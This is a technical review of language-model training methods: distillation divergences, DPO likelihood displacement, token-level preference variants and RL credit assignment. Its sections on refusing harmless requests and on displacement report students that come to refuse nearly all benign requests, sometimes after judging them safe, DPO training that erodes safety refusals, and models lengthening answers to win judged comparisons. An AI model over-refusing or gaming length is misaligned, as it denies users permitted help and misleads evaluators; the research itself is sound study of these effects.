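Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, distilled Llama models with eight billion parameters into models with one billion, testing student-written and teacher-written text, each with forward and reverse KL. Across medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, the best average accuracy was 72 per cent with student-written text and 73 per cent with teacher-written text. Forward KL gave 71 to 73 per cent in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35 to 72 per cent. On the arithmetic puzzle, student-written text was clearly better with reverse KL at a low learning rate, while forward KL worked well with either kind of text. On a harder version of the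 puzzle, student-written text raised accuracy by 10 to 15 per cent with both forward and reverse KL.

Shao and colleagues found a much larger difference on hard mathematics. Their four-billion-parameter student scored 57.7 per cent on MATH500 before distillation, 55.4 after training on the teacher's responses and 79.1 after on-policy distillation. Length may explain part of the disagreement, since longer responses give a student more chances to drift. In the main tests by Piskorz and colleagues, the teacher's responses averaged only 94 to 135 tokens. On mathematics problems with responses averaging 622 tokens, student-written text with reverse KL performed better, though they ran each setting only once. The two studies also used different models and training set-ups, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of length.

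The choice of divergence affects which tokens the student learns. Forward KL changes each logit in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. Reverse KL multiplies the change by the student's probability, so the logit of a token the student almost never writes hardly changes. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, trained a student to use 96 features of Python libraries released after the student was. The student learned them quickly with forward KL and much more slowly with reverse KL. On mathematics the student could already partly do, reverse KL matched or beat forward KL. Zucchet and Linderman add that forward and reverse KL give nearly the same gradient once the student is close to the teacher.

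### The pull towards agreement

Strauss and colleagues work out what the future log-ratios do to each token. Write R(s) for the reverse KL divergence between the student's and teacher's distributions over complete endings after prefix s. By the chain rule,

R(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · [ log( π(a | s) / π_T(a | s) ) + R(s + a) ]

Treat the logits at each prefix as free to vary independently. R(s + a) then depends only on logits at later prefixes, so differentiating with respect to the logits at s affects only π(a | s). A gradient step changes the logit of token a in proportion to

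sequence level: π(s) · π(a | s) · [ log( π_T(a | s) / π(a | s) ) − R(s + a) + R(s) ]

token level: π(s) · π(a | s) · [ log( π_T(a | s) / π(a | s) ) + K(s) ]

Here π(s) is the probability that the student reaches the prefix, and K(s) is the reverse KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. R(s) and K(s) are the same for every candidate token. The log-ratio favours tokens that the teacher gives more probability than the student does. At the sequence level, −R(s + a) also favours tokens after which the student and teacher already produce similar endings, even if the teacher gives those tokens almost no probability. Strauss and colleagues call this the future agreement bias. "Bias" here describes the direction of learning, and the sequence-level formula is still the exact gradient of its objective.

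The sequence-level update is the same as a token-level reverse-KL update towards an altered teacher:

altered teacher(a | s) ∝ π_T(a | s) · exp( −R(s + a) )

This has the same form as the exact next-token rule for a reward, with −R in place of the soft value. The two updates agree at a prefix only when R is the same after every candidate token. Once the student matches the teacher at all later positions, R is zero everywhere and the alteration disappears. Sequence-level training therefore tends to settle the last tokens first, and until they settle, the first tokens can move in the wrong direction.

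If the student can represent the teacher, both objectives have the teacher as their optimum, so the bias affects only how training reaches it. If the student cannot, the final results can differ, and the token-level result is not always better. Strauss and colleagues cite a proof by Agrawal and colleagues that token-level distillation can converge to a worse solution than sequence-level distillation in a simple two-step problem of this kind.

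### A tree with a tempting wrong branch

The route can be extremely long. Strauss and colleagues analyse a task in which a response is a path down a binary tree of depth L, where A means left and B means right. Only the path that goes left at every step is correct. The teacher writes A with probability 1 − e^−L at the first step, and at every later step if the first was A. If the first step was B, it chooses between A and B at random from then on. The student initially chooses at random at every step.

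Student and teacher agree exactly after B, so R is zero there. After A, each of the remaining L − 1 steps adds about L/2 − log 2 to the divergence, so R grows with the square of L. The teacher's log-odds in favour of A at the root are only about L. At a depth of 40, the log-odds are 40 and R is 753, so the sequence-level gradient points towards B. With a step size of 1, the first update cuts the probability of starting with A from 0.5 to about 10^−155.

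Recovery is slow because the update at the root is multiplied by the student's probability of writing A, which is now almost zero. Every update in the left half of the tree is multiplied by the same probability, so the student also stops learning the correct path. Strauss and colleagues prove that, with step size η, the student needs at least exp(ηL²/16) updates to succeed with probability 1 − ε.

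Token-level training never lowers the probability of A at the root. As that probability rises, the student visits the left half more often and learns the later steps. The number of updates is at most about

L + 16L log(4L) / η + 16L / (ηε)

which is O(L ln L) for fixed η and ε. With a depth of 40, a step size of 1 and a target success rate of 90 per cent, the token-level student needs fewer than 9,700 updates, and the sequence-level student needs more than 10^43.

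The size of this gap depends on the teacher becoming more certain as the tree gets deeper, but the wrong first step does not. If the teacher writes A with probability 0.99 however deep the tree is, its log-odds at the root are 4.6, and each step after A adds 1.6 to R. The first update then already favours B in a tree of depth four.

The theorem also assumes a student that stores separate logits for every prefix. Strauss and colleagues repeated the task with a small transformer, a depth of 15 and a teacher that errs once in 10,000 steps. The sequence-level student soon gave B nearly all the probability at the root and corrected this only after it matched the teacher at later positions, but it recovered within 300 updates. It probably recovered so much faster than the theorem's student because a transformer shares its weights between prefixes and the optimiser in this test enlarges small gradients.

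### Refusing harmless requests

A refusal resembles the wrong branch of the tree. Most refusals are short and use stock phrases, so a student and teacher that both start to refuse will usually finish similarly. A helpful answer can continue in many ways, and the two models can differ at any of hundreds of tokens.

Suppose the teacher answers a harmless request 80 per cent of the time and refuses it otherwise. If R is 30 after the opening of an answer and 1 after the opening of a refusal, the altered teacher answers about once in a trillion attempts. The student's first few tokens largely decide whether it answers or refuses, so the altered teacher's influence on those tokens can change the whole response.

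Strauss and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-8B as the teacher. They took 6,000 requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, half harmful and half benign. Some were direct, and others were disguised in ways typical of attempts to get around a model's safety training. The researchers instructed the model to refuse any request it considered unsafe. They removed a few very long prompts, leaving 5,967, and each student went through these four times. Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal.

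The teacher refused 17.5 per cent of the benign requests. After training, the sequence-level student refused nearly all the benign requests and nearly all the harmful ones. The token-level students' refusal rates moved towards the teacher's, falling for benign requests and rising for harmful ones. This held for forward KL, reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two.

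The researchers then let both models reason before answering. Reasoning adds varied text to every response, which could have weakened the tendency to refuse. It delayed the over-refusal slightly, but the sequence-level student still eventually refused nearly all benign requests, compared with 7.5 per cent for the teacher. Sometimes the student concluded in its reasoning that a request was safe, then refused it. After reasoning, the student still has to choose between a short refusal and a long answer, so the same difference in R applies.

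A second pair of models, with Gemma-3-4B as the student and Gemma-3-27B as the teacher, gave the same result. With the original prompt, the student refused 10 per cent of benign requests and the teacher 32 per cent, so even perfect imitation would have raised the student's rate. Strauss and colleagues therefore reworded the prompt, after which the student refused 19.5 per cent and the teacher 12 per cent. Sequence-level training again led the student to refuse nearly all benign requests, while token-level training lowered its refusal rate.

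Sequence-level gradients are also noisier, but noise alone is unlikely to push two model families towards refusal in every version of the test. The over-refusal may not be permanent. The sequence-level objective is still lowest when the student refuses as often as the teacher, so longer training might reverse the effect. But as in the tree, a student that rarely answers gets little training in matching the teacher's answers.

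The same mechanism may explain why earlier work on sequence-level distillation reported very short or repetitive responses. Once a response ends, there are no more tokens on which the student and teacher can differ. They also tend to differ little on repetitive text, because both tend to continue a repetition once it has started. Strauss and colleagues also expect sequence-level training to make a student output "I don't know" too often if its instructions allow it to abstain, but they did not test this.

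### When the pull helps

The bias is useful if the predictable branch is also a good one. Strauss and colleagues change the tree task so that every path starting with B is correct, along with the original path. The training is identical, but the sequence-level student now succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε after one update. Token-level training still follows the teacher towards the harder path, and the number of updates this takes grows at least as fast as L ln L with forward KL and ln L with reverse KL.

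They found a similar advantage for sequence-level training on 6,000 arithmetic problems. The models could work out the answer or write a call to a calculator, which mostly meant copying the expression from the problem. The Qwen teacher used the calculator in 7.2 per cent of its responses. The sequence-level student learned to use it for nearly every problem, and its accuracy rose above the teacher's to almost 100 per cent. Token-level students used the calculator less and were much less accurate. The Gemma models showed the same pattern.

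However, the models were prompted to solve problems directly unless that risked an error, which partly explains the teacher's low rate of calculator use. The sequence-level student gained accuracy by departing from the teacher's behaviour. This gain may be temporary, because a student trained to the optimum would use the calculator as rarely as the teacher does, and its accuracy could fall on the way. A developer who wants the higher accuracy would have to stop training early or reward accuracy directly.

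### Several teachers

When several teachers disagree, the pull towards responses they agree on can persist at the optimum. In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the student that minimises the weighted average divergence from teachers π_i, with weights w_i that sum to one. For forward KL, the optimum is the weighted arithmetic mean of the teachers' probabilities for complete responses. For reverse KL, it is the weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

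To generate from the geometric mean one token at a time, the student needs a value for each prefix:

g(a | s) = π₁(a | s)^w₁ × π₂(a | s)^w₂ × …

V(s) = Σ_a g(a | s) · V(s + a), with V = 1 for a finished response

π(a | s) = g(a | s) · V(s + a) / V(s)

The value term is necessary because rescaling g at each prefix without it would be local normalisation, which causes the errors described earlier for masks and temperature. The value term also measures how much the teachers agree on the endings after s. V(s) is 1 if they agree on all of them and lower otherwise, and −log V(s) is the smallest average reverse KL divergence from the teachers that any student could achieve over those endings. With a single teacher, V is always 1, so the bias disappears at the optimum.

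Di and colleagues illustrate the effect with an expert of weight 0.9 and an uninformed teacher of weight 0.1 that chooses between tokens a and b at random. The expert's first token is a with probability 0.99. If it starts with a, each later token is also a with probability 0.99. If it starts with b, it chooses each later token at random. Their example gives the following probabilities of starting with a:

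| Response length | Forward KL | Reverse KL, whole responses | Reverse KL, each token separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.98 |

If the response opens with b, the teachers agree on everything that follows and V is 1. If it opens with a, each further token lowers V by about 6 per cent, and from a length of 68 tokens the wrong opening, b, becomes more probable than a. The single most probable response is still the expert's, which has a at every step. Each response that starts with b is much less probable, but there are so many of them that their combined probability is higher.

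For short responses, reverse KL can preserve more of the expert's knowledge than forward KL. Suppose there are ten possible responses, and the expert gives the only correct one a probability of 0.99. If the expert has a weight of 0.9 and an uninformed second teacher has a weight of 0.1, the correct response has a probability of 0.98 under reverse KL and 0.90 under forward KL. But a confidently wrong teacher can do more harm under reverse KL. If the second teacher gives the correct response a probability of 10^−18, its probability falls to about 0.5 under reverse KL, while under forward KL it never falls below 0.89.

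These results can also matter when a developer uses only one external teacher, because, as Di and colleagues note, a penalty for moving away from the student's starting point acts like a second teacher. With reverse KL over whole responses, the optimum then favours openings after which the teacher and the original student agree, and further training does not remove that preference.

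## Preference training: one comparison, many token choices

In distillation, a teacher gives the student a target for every token. A preference dataset gives only one label for each pair of complete responses, which is the rater's choice between them. DPO trains a policy on such labels by assuming the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response y_w to response y_l is σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ). DPO replaces the difference in rewards with β times the difference between the responses' log-ratios to the reference model, since the Z(x) terms cancel. Write S(y) for the log-ratio of a complete response, which is the sum of its token log-ratios ρ₁ to ρ_T. The loss for one pair is

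L = −log σ( β · S(y_w) − β · S(y_l) )

The difference inside σ is called the margin. The loss depends on each response only through S. The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen response and lowers that of every token in the rejected one, all with the same weight, β · σ(−margin). If the two responses begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel. After the first difference, a wrong number and a comma get the same weight, so the model has to learn which one mattered from other pairs and from how the network generalises.

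### What comparisons cannot identify

Rafailov and colleagues read β · ρ_n as a reward for token n. The rewards of a response's tokens then add up to the reward that DPO compares. But many other sets of token rewards have the same totals. Let Φ be any function of prefixes that is zero for the prompt and for every finished response, and change the token rewards to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s + a) − Φ(s)

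When we add these up along a response, each intermediate Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total stays the same. For example, suppose three tokens have rewards of 0, 0 and 2. If Φ is 3 after the first token and −1 after the second, the new rewards are 3, −4 and 3, which also add up to 2.

Conversely, if two sets of token rewards give every complete response the same total, let Φ(s) be the difference between them accumulated up to prefix s. Φ is well defined because only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix, and it is zero before the first token and after the last. Comparisons of complete responses therefore determine token rewards only up to a choice of Φ, however many comparisons a developer collects.

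This ambiguity does not affect the optimal policy, because π_opt depends only on the totals. Rafailov and colleagues use this fact to show that DPO's log-ratios can represent any token-level reward, up to a choice of Φ. A developer who could learn the totals for all responses would not need to know how each total is divided among tokens. But real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so the totals for the rest depend on how the model generalises.

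The choice of Φ does matter to a method that gives tokens different weights. In the example, doubling the second token's weight leaves the first set of rewards totalling 2 but changes the second set's total to −2. DPO's log-ratios correspond to one choice of Φ, which follows from the requirement that next-token probabilities sum to one and not from raters' judgements of individual tokens.

### How both responses can become less likely

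The loss falls as the margin grows, and the margin can grow in several ways. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.2 and the rejected response 0.1, with β = 1.

| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Chosen probability | Rejected probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| +1 | −2 | 0.54 | 0.014 | 0.05 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

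The last two rows have the same margin and loss. But in the last row, both responses have become less likely, and about 0.22 of the probability has moved to responses that no rater compared.

The chosen response's probability can fall even when training is working correctly. At the exact optimum, a response's log-ratio is the difference between its reward and the prompt's soft value, divided by β. A mediocre response that beat a worse one should therefore become less likely if the model can write better ones. Rafailov and colleagues add that the average log-ratio over the reference model's responses is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. The chosen responses then resemble the reference model's output, so their average log-ratio has to fall.

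This cannot be the whole explanation, because Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, observed the same fall in base models without that fine-tuning. They call it likelihood displacement, and describe it as catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse responses. In their simplest experiment, they trained a model with DPO on one prompt, where it had to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. Displacement therefore does not require a sum over tokens, since these responses have only one token. A loss that depends only on a difference is enough when responses share parameters.

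The geometry of the token vectors explains where the probability goes. A token's logit is the inner product of the prefix's vector and the token's vector. Training on a pair moves the prefix vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is chosen over "Never", and the token vectors stay fixed at (1, 0) for "No", (1.2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes". The direction is then (−0.2, −1). Its first coordinate, which represents negative meaning, is below zero because "Never" has a larger value there than "No". Moving the prefix vector by five times this difference changes the logits by −1 for "No", −6.2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". If their probabilities were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, they become 0.52, almost zero and 0.48.

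For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the prefix vectors along the chosen and rejected responses. The score is

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

They trained three models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The probability of the chosen responses rose for pairs with low scores and fell further as scores increased. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

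Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, using pairs of responses that each model had written. For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on test prompts. Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding a log loss on the chosen responses also prevented it but raised refusal rates less than filtering the pairs did.

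How much harm displacement does depends on what else the model might write. Razin and colleagues expect displacement to be mostly harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has often improved results. It is more harmful in mathematics, because only a few responses to a problem are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) connects displacement to reports that DPO degrades mathematical reasoning.

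Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the problem to the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that applies the penalty only to responses in the dataset. Each such response contributes π_ref · t log t to the penalty, where t is its new probability divided by its old one. This term is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any inside it, every response in the dataset has at most 37 per cent of its original probability at the optimum of this objective. Because the usual objective leads to the same loss, the result shows only that the loss allows this outcome, not that DPO must reach it.

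Their replacement, SquaredPO, uses (log t)²/2, which is lowest when the probability has not changed. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the original model.

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.6 per cent of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first training pass became even less likely in every later pass, compared with 4.2 per cent under the new loss, SquaredPO. SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training, but the models trained with it were barely better than the original model. Pipano and colleagues did not tune SquaredPO's settings.

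A falling reward for chosen responses does not always mean displacement. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, reports that DPO's reward for chosen responses rose, then fell to about +2, while the reward for rejected responses fell to −25. A reward of +2 means that the chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model, so this case does not meet Razin and colleagues' definition of displacement.

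### Length in the sum

Because S sums log-ratios over tokens, a small change at every token has a larger effect on a longer response. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 200. If a change in style raises every log-ratio by 0.01, the two sums rise by 4 and 2, so S(y_w) − S(y_l) grows by 2 without any improvement in content. If the lengths are reversed, lowering every log-ratio by 0.01 also increases the difference by 2, but makes both responses less likely. This fits Razin and colleagues' observation that pairs with high CHES scores often have a longer rejected response.

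SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, uses no reference model, and its reward is proportional to the average log-probability per token, log π(y | x) / T, where T is the response's length in tokens. Pipano and colleagues point out that dividing by length is like using a different β for each length.

Length normalisation removes the advantage of having more tokens, but it also changes the target. Suppose we keep the reference model and set the reward equal to β · S(y) / T plus a constant c for the prompt. A policy that fits the rewards then has

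S(y) = T · ( r(x, y) − c ) / β

If two responses have the same reward above c but one has twice as many tokens, its log-ratio is twice as large. At π_opt, the two log-ratios would be equal.

*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compares these losses on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a strong baseline. The win rates below are corrected for the judge's bias toward longer answers. R-DPO is a DPO variant designed to keep models from exploiting answer length.

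| Method | Llama3-8B win rate | Average tokens | Mistral-7B win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.5% | 956 | 8.1% | 998 |
| DPO | 16.0% | 1,713 | 15.1% | 1,657 |
| R-DPO | 17.1% | 1,801 | 16.0% | 1,521 |
| SimPO | 21.3% | 1,718 | 16.8% | 1,906 |

SimPO had the highest win rates, but its answers were no shorter than DPO's. Evidently, a model can still learn to write longer answers with a length-normalised loss, perhaps because the preferred answers in the data are longer. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of length normalisation from that of dropping the reference model.

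### Does DPO find the tokens that matter?

The evidence on DPO's token rewards comes largely from inspecting individual examples. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries. In one example, the post was about a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job, and they changed a correct summary to say "250k" and "management". The model gave low rewards to the wrong words, while the rewards of the other tokens stayed about the same, including those between the two errors.

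*Bridging and Modeling Correlations* gives a less favourable example, in which the model had to sort five numbers in descending order and name the first. DPO gave a lower reward to some wrong tokens, such as "13", but its rewards were otherwise nearly uniform, even for important phrases such as "descending order".

Neither example is conclusive, and even a perfect DPO model might not highlight the words a reader would. At the optimum, a token's reward is the change in soft value it causes. If an early phrase makes a later error almost inevitable, the phrase gets the low reward and the error gets a reward near zero. A better test would sample many completions from just before and just after each token, then check whether the change in their quality matches the token's reward.

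### Weighting the tokens

Several methods multiply each token's log-ratio by a weight before summing the results. In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive such a loss by splitting the whole-response objective into one problem per token position. They prove that the maximum of the original objective is at most the sum of the maxima of the separate problems.

The bound is correct, but solving the problems separately does not solve the original one. In the two-step example from the section on looking ahead, the whole-response maximum is 1.25 at β = 1. The first token earns no reward, so the first problem's best policy copies the reference model and scores 0. The second problem counts only the second token's reward and penalty, so its best policy always starts with B, without a penalty for that choice, and scores 1.39. The two maxima add up to 1.39, which is above 1.25, and no single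 policy can achieve both maxima.

Zhu and colleagues then draw the prefixes from fixed data instead of from the policy, so each problem leaves out its token's effect on later tokens. In the example, the policy would start with A half the time instead of the optimal 43 per cent. The split is exact only if the token rewards already include the change in soft value.

Unequal weights also leave normalising terms that no longer cancel between the two responses. Zhu and colleagues drop these terms, arguing that they do not depend on the policy and that σ is increasing. This argument holds for a single pair whose label is certain, but Bradley–Terry labels are noisy. Suppose raters prefer one response 80 per cent of the time, the weights do not depend on the label, and the dropped terms add to 1. The weighted margin should be log 4 − 1, or 0.39, but training without those terms gives 1.39. Zhao,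 Wang and Wu (2026), who use a loss of the same form in *Se-DPO*, acknowledge that the terms do not cancel and call their loss an approximation.

TGDPO gets its token information from an earlier DPO model. It weights each token by 1 + α · r̂ in the chosen response and 1 − α · r̂ in the rejected one, where r̂ is the earlier model's reward for that token and α is a positive constant. The method needs no new labels, but it relies on how DPO divides the reward among tokens, which the comparisons did not determine.

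Se-DPO weights tokens using the model it is training. A small network sets each token's weight from the size of its current reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that point. Zhao and colleagues assume that large log-ratios mark important tokens, especially where the reference model was confident. They update the weights throughout training because the tokens with the highest weights change. Only a third of the tokens in the top fifth by weight at an early stage were still in the top fifth at the end.

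Both teams trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses after a reward model, either PairRM or ArmoRM, had ranked them. Arena-Hard works like AlpacaEval 2 but has harder questions, and MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. The win rates are not corrected for response length.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, PairRM | Arena-Hard, PairRM | AlpacaEval 2, ArmoRM | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM | MT-Bench, ArmoRM |
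|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.6% | 21.4% | 30.6% | 21.4% | 7.9 |
| DPO | 41.7% | 30.4% | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| SimPO | 39.8% | 28.7% | 37.0% | 28.1% | 7.8 |
| TGDPO | 43.9% | 34.3% | 42.5% | 40.5% | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 47.2% | 42.6% | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

TGDPO beat DPO by 1.7 to 4.3 points on the first two benchmarks. Its largest gains came with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where its win rate rose by 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 points on MT-Bench. Se-DPO gained more with the eight-billion-parameter model, but its MT-Bench score fell below the original model's, so some of the improvement on single questions may have made longer conversations worse.

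TGDPO's clearest advantage was stability. When Zhu and colleagues trained until the loss stopped falling, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped to 30.7 per cent and SimPO's to 4.6, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9. When they took token rewards from a much weaker DPO model, TGDPO still reached 42.8 per cent. They consider this a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the benefit depends little on which tokens get the credit.

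### Assuming a comparison at every token

*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the Bradley–Terry model applies at every position. In its method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), the probability that the chosen response's token t beats the rejected response's token t is σ of the difference between their scores, where each token is scored given the prefix in its own response. TBPO therefore treats the whole-response label as evidence about every position.

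After the responses diverge, tokens at the same position may be unrelated, such as a comma in one response and part of a name in the other. TBPO corrects for the difference in value between the two prefixes. The TBPO-Q variant learns this correction with a small added network, while the TBPO-A variant estimates it from KL divergences. The loss averages over positions up to the end of the shorter response, so the extra tokens in the longer one have no direct effect.

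The assumption is also hard to reconcile with one comparison per pair. Nguyen and colleagues define the probability that one response beats another as the product of the probabilities at each position. For two equally good responses of two tokens each, this gives each response a 0.25 probability of beating the other, so the probabilities sum to 0.5 rather than 1.

They prove that a model with enough capacity recovers the optimal policy at every prefix. However, this policy is optimal for a different objective from DPO's, because it scores each token by the mean reward the reference model would earn afterwards, as Controlled Decoding does. In the two-step example, it starts with A 36 per cent of the time, rather than the 43 per cent under DPO's optimum.

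The measured gains were nonetheless substantial. The table gives average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. TDPO and TIS-DPO are earlier token-level variants of DPO. BPO uses the same family of loss functions as TBPO but compares complete responses.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| BPO | 58.3 | 65.7 |
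| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 70.5 |

BPO did worse than DPO, so the family of loss functions does not explain TBPO's lead. Averaging over positions might explain it, since it is a form of length normalisation. On 200 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, TBPO's responses were shorter than those of the other methods and were preferred more often. Comparing TBPO with a version of DPO that averages log-ratios over the same positions would show how much the token-level comparisons add.

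### Getting token information from outside

Other methods collect new information about parts of a response. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o score every sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. Their loss uses the scores as weights and pairs the best sentences of the chosen response with the worst of the rejected one. They assume that a sentence's score applies equally to all its tokens. On Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 27.0 per cent with 2D-DPO and 25.9 per cent with DPO, while Qwen2-7B-Instruct had 30.3 and 29.4 per cent. Both gains are within the benchmark's margin of error, about two points. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, the gains were 0.4 and 2.4 points respectively.

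*Bridging and Modeling Correlations* changes the pairs instead. GPT-4 edits the rejected response, using the chosen one as a guide, and the edited version becomes the new chosen response. The two responses then differ mainly in the words that needed correcting, assuming GPT-4 changes the right ones.

With Llama3-8B, training on the edited pairs with the ordinary DPO loss raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.0 to 20.6 per cent and shortened the average answer from 1,713 to 1,269 tokens. Weighting tokens by the model's confidence, without editing, gave a win rate of only 17.7 per cent, and having a language model score each token gave 17.2 per cent. Combining editing with confidence weighting gave 22.4 per cent.

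In Razin and colleagues' tests, the number of edits did not predict displacement, so edited pairs are not necessarily more prone to it just because they are more alike. Even a one-word correction can change an answer's meaning completely. Before training, a developer could compute CHES scores for the edited pairs to check whether the model represents the two versions differently enough.

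## Sharing one reward among many tokens

Reinforcement learning scores each response separately instead of comparing pairs, but REINFORCE and GRPO still give every token the advantage of the whole response. With fresh samples this produces the right gradient on average. Write R for the final score, A_n for the advantage of token n and, as before, ω_n for ∇ log π(y_n | s_n). Then

E[ R · ω_n ] = E[ A_n · ω_n ]

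For a given prefix and next token, the average of R is the expected score after that token. Subtracting the expected score before the token gives A_n and, like any baseline, leaves the average gradient unchanged. But in a single sample, R also depends on the random choices of all the other tokens, and this noise averages out only over many samples.

### One decisive token in a thousand

Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens. Each is a choice between two equally likely words, and only the 400th choice decides whether the answer is correct. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the baseline is 0.5, so every token gets an advantage of +0.5 if the answer is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong. If each choice has its own logit and the step size is 1, training on one answer moves every logit by 0.25.

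For the 400th token, this change always makes the right word more likely. For the other 999 tokens, its direction is random, because the update makes whatever the model wrote more likely if the answer was correct and less likely if it was wrong. The squared size of the noise is 999 times that of the signal, so it takes about 1,000 responses to make them equal. With exact token advantages, one response would be enough, because the other 999 logits would not change.

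Real text produces less noise than this, because most tokens are nearly certain and such tokens contribute little to the gradient. If the model picked one of the two words 99 per cent of the time at each of the other 999 positions, about 40 responses would be enough. The noise still grows with the number of uncertain tokens, so long reasoning makes the problem worse.

### Value models

Write V̂(s) for the final score that PPO's value model predicts from prefix s. Leaving KL penalties aside, the change in prediction at token n is

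δ_n = V̂(s_{n+1}) − V̂(s_n)

with the actual score in place of the prediction after the last token. PPO's estimate of the token's advantage is a weighted sum of this change and the later ones:

δ_n + λ δ_{n+1} + λ² δ_{n+2} + …

The developer chooses λ between 0 and 1. When λ = 1, the sum equals R − V̂(s_n). The value model is then only a baseline, so its mistakes can't bias the average gradient, but the noise from later tokens remains. When λ = 0, the sum equals δ_n, which removes that noise, but the estimate then depends entirely on the value model. Brown and colleagues describe intermediate values as a compromise between bias and variance.

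In the example, a perfect value model predicts 0.5 up to the 400th token and then 0 or 1. With λ = 0, the decisive token gets all the credit. If the prediction changes ten tokens too late, the decisive token gets no credit with λ = 0, but 60 per cent with λ = 0.95.

A value model can also fail to learn anything about early text. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) cites experiments in which value models trained on final scores gave nearly constant predictions for early steps. If the prediction never changes, the only nonzero δ is at the last token. With λ = 0.95, a token 200 places earlier receives about 0.004 per cent of that δ, so training on the opening of the response practically stops. Raising λ to 1 restores the signal but also brings back all the noise.

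Estimating values with a separate model takes a lot of memory, while adding a small output layer to the policy network takes little. Brown and colleagues used the second design for KLQ, which fits a soft Q-function to the same kind of weighted returns by squared error. They prove that its updates match those of a modified PPO. In tests with one-billion-parameter models on summarisation and dialogue, KLQ did about as well as PPO on the penalised objective with the same computation per update, and a language model judge preferred KLQ's responses more often.

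### Restarting from the middle

A program can also estimate the value of a prefix by letting the policy finish it several times and averaging the scores. VinePPO, a 2024 method, does this at intermediate steps of a solution. The estimates are correct on average, and the method doesn't use a value model, which could collapse. Emadi attributes VinePPO's success to the shorter distance between a step and its feedback.

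The drawback is that the method requires generating much more text. For a response of 20 steps, sampling eight continuations from each step produces about as much text as 80 more full responses, since the average continuation is half as long as the original. The estimates are also rough. When the policy succeeds about half the time, the difference between two averages of eight continuations has a standard error of 0.25. That is precise enough to detect a step that settles the answer, but a step that raises the chance of success by 0.05 would need about 200 continuations on each side just to make the standard error as small as the effect.

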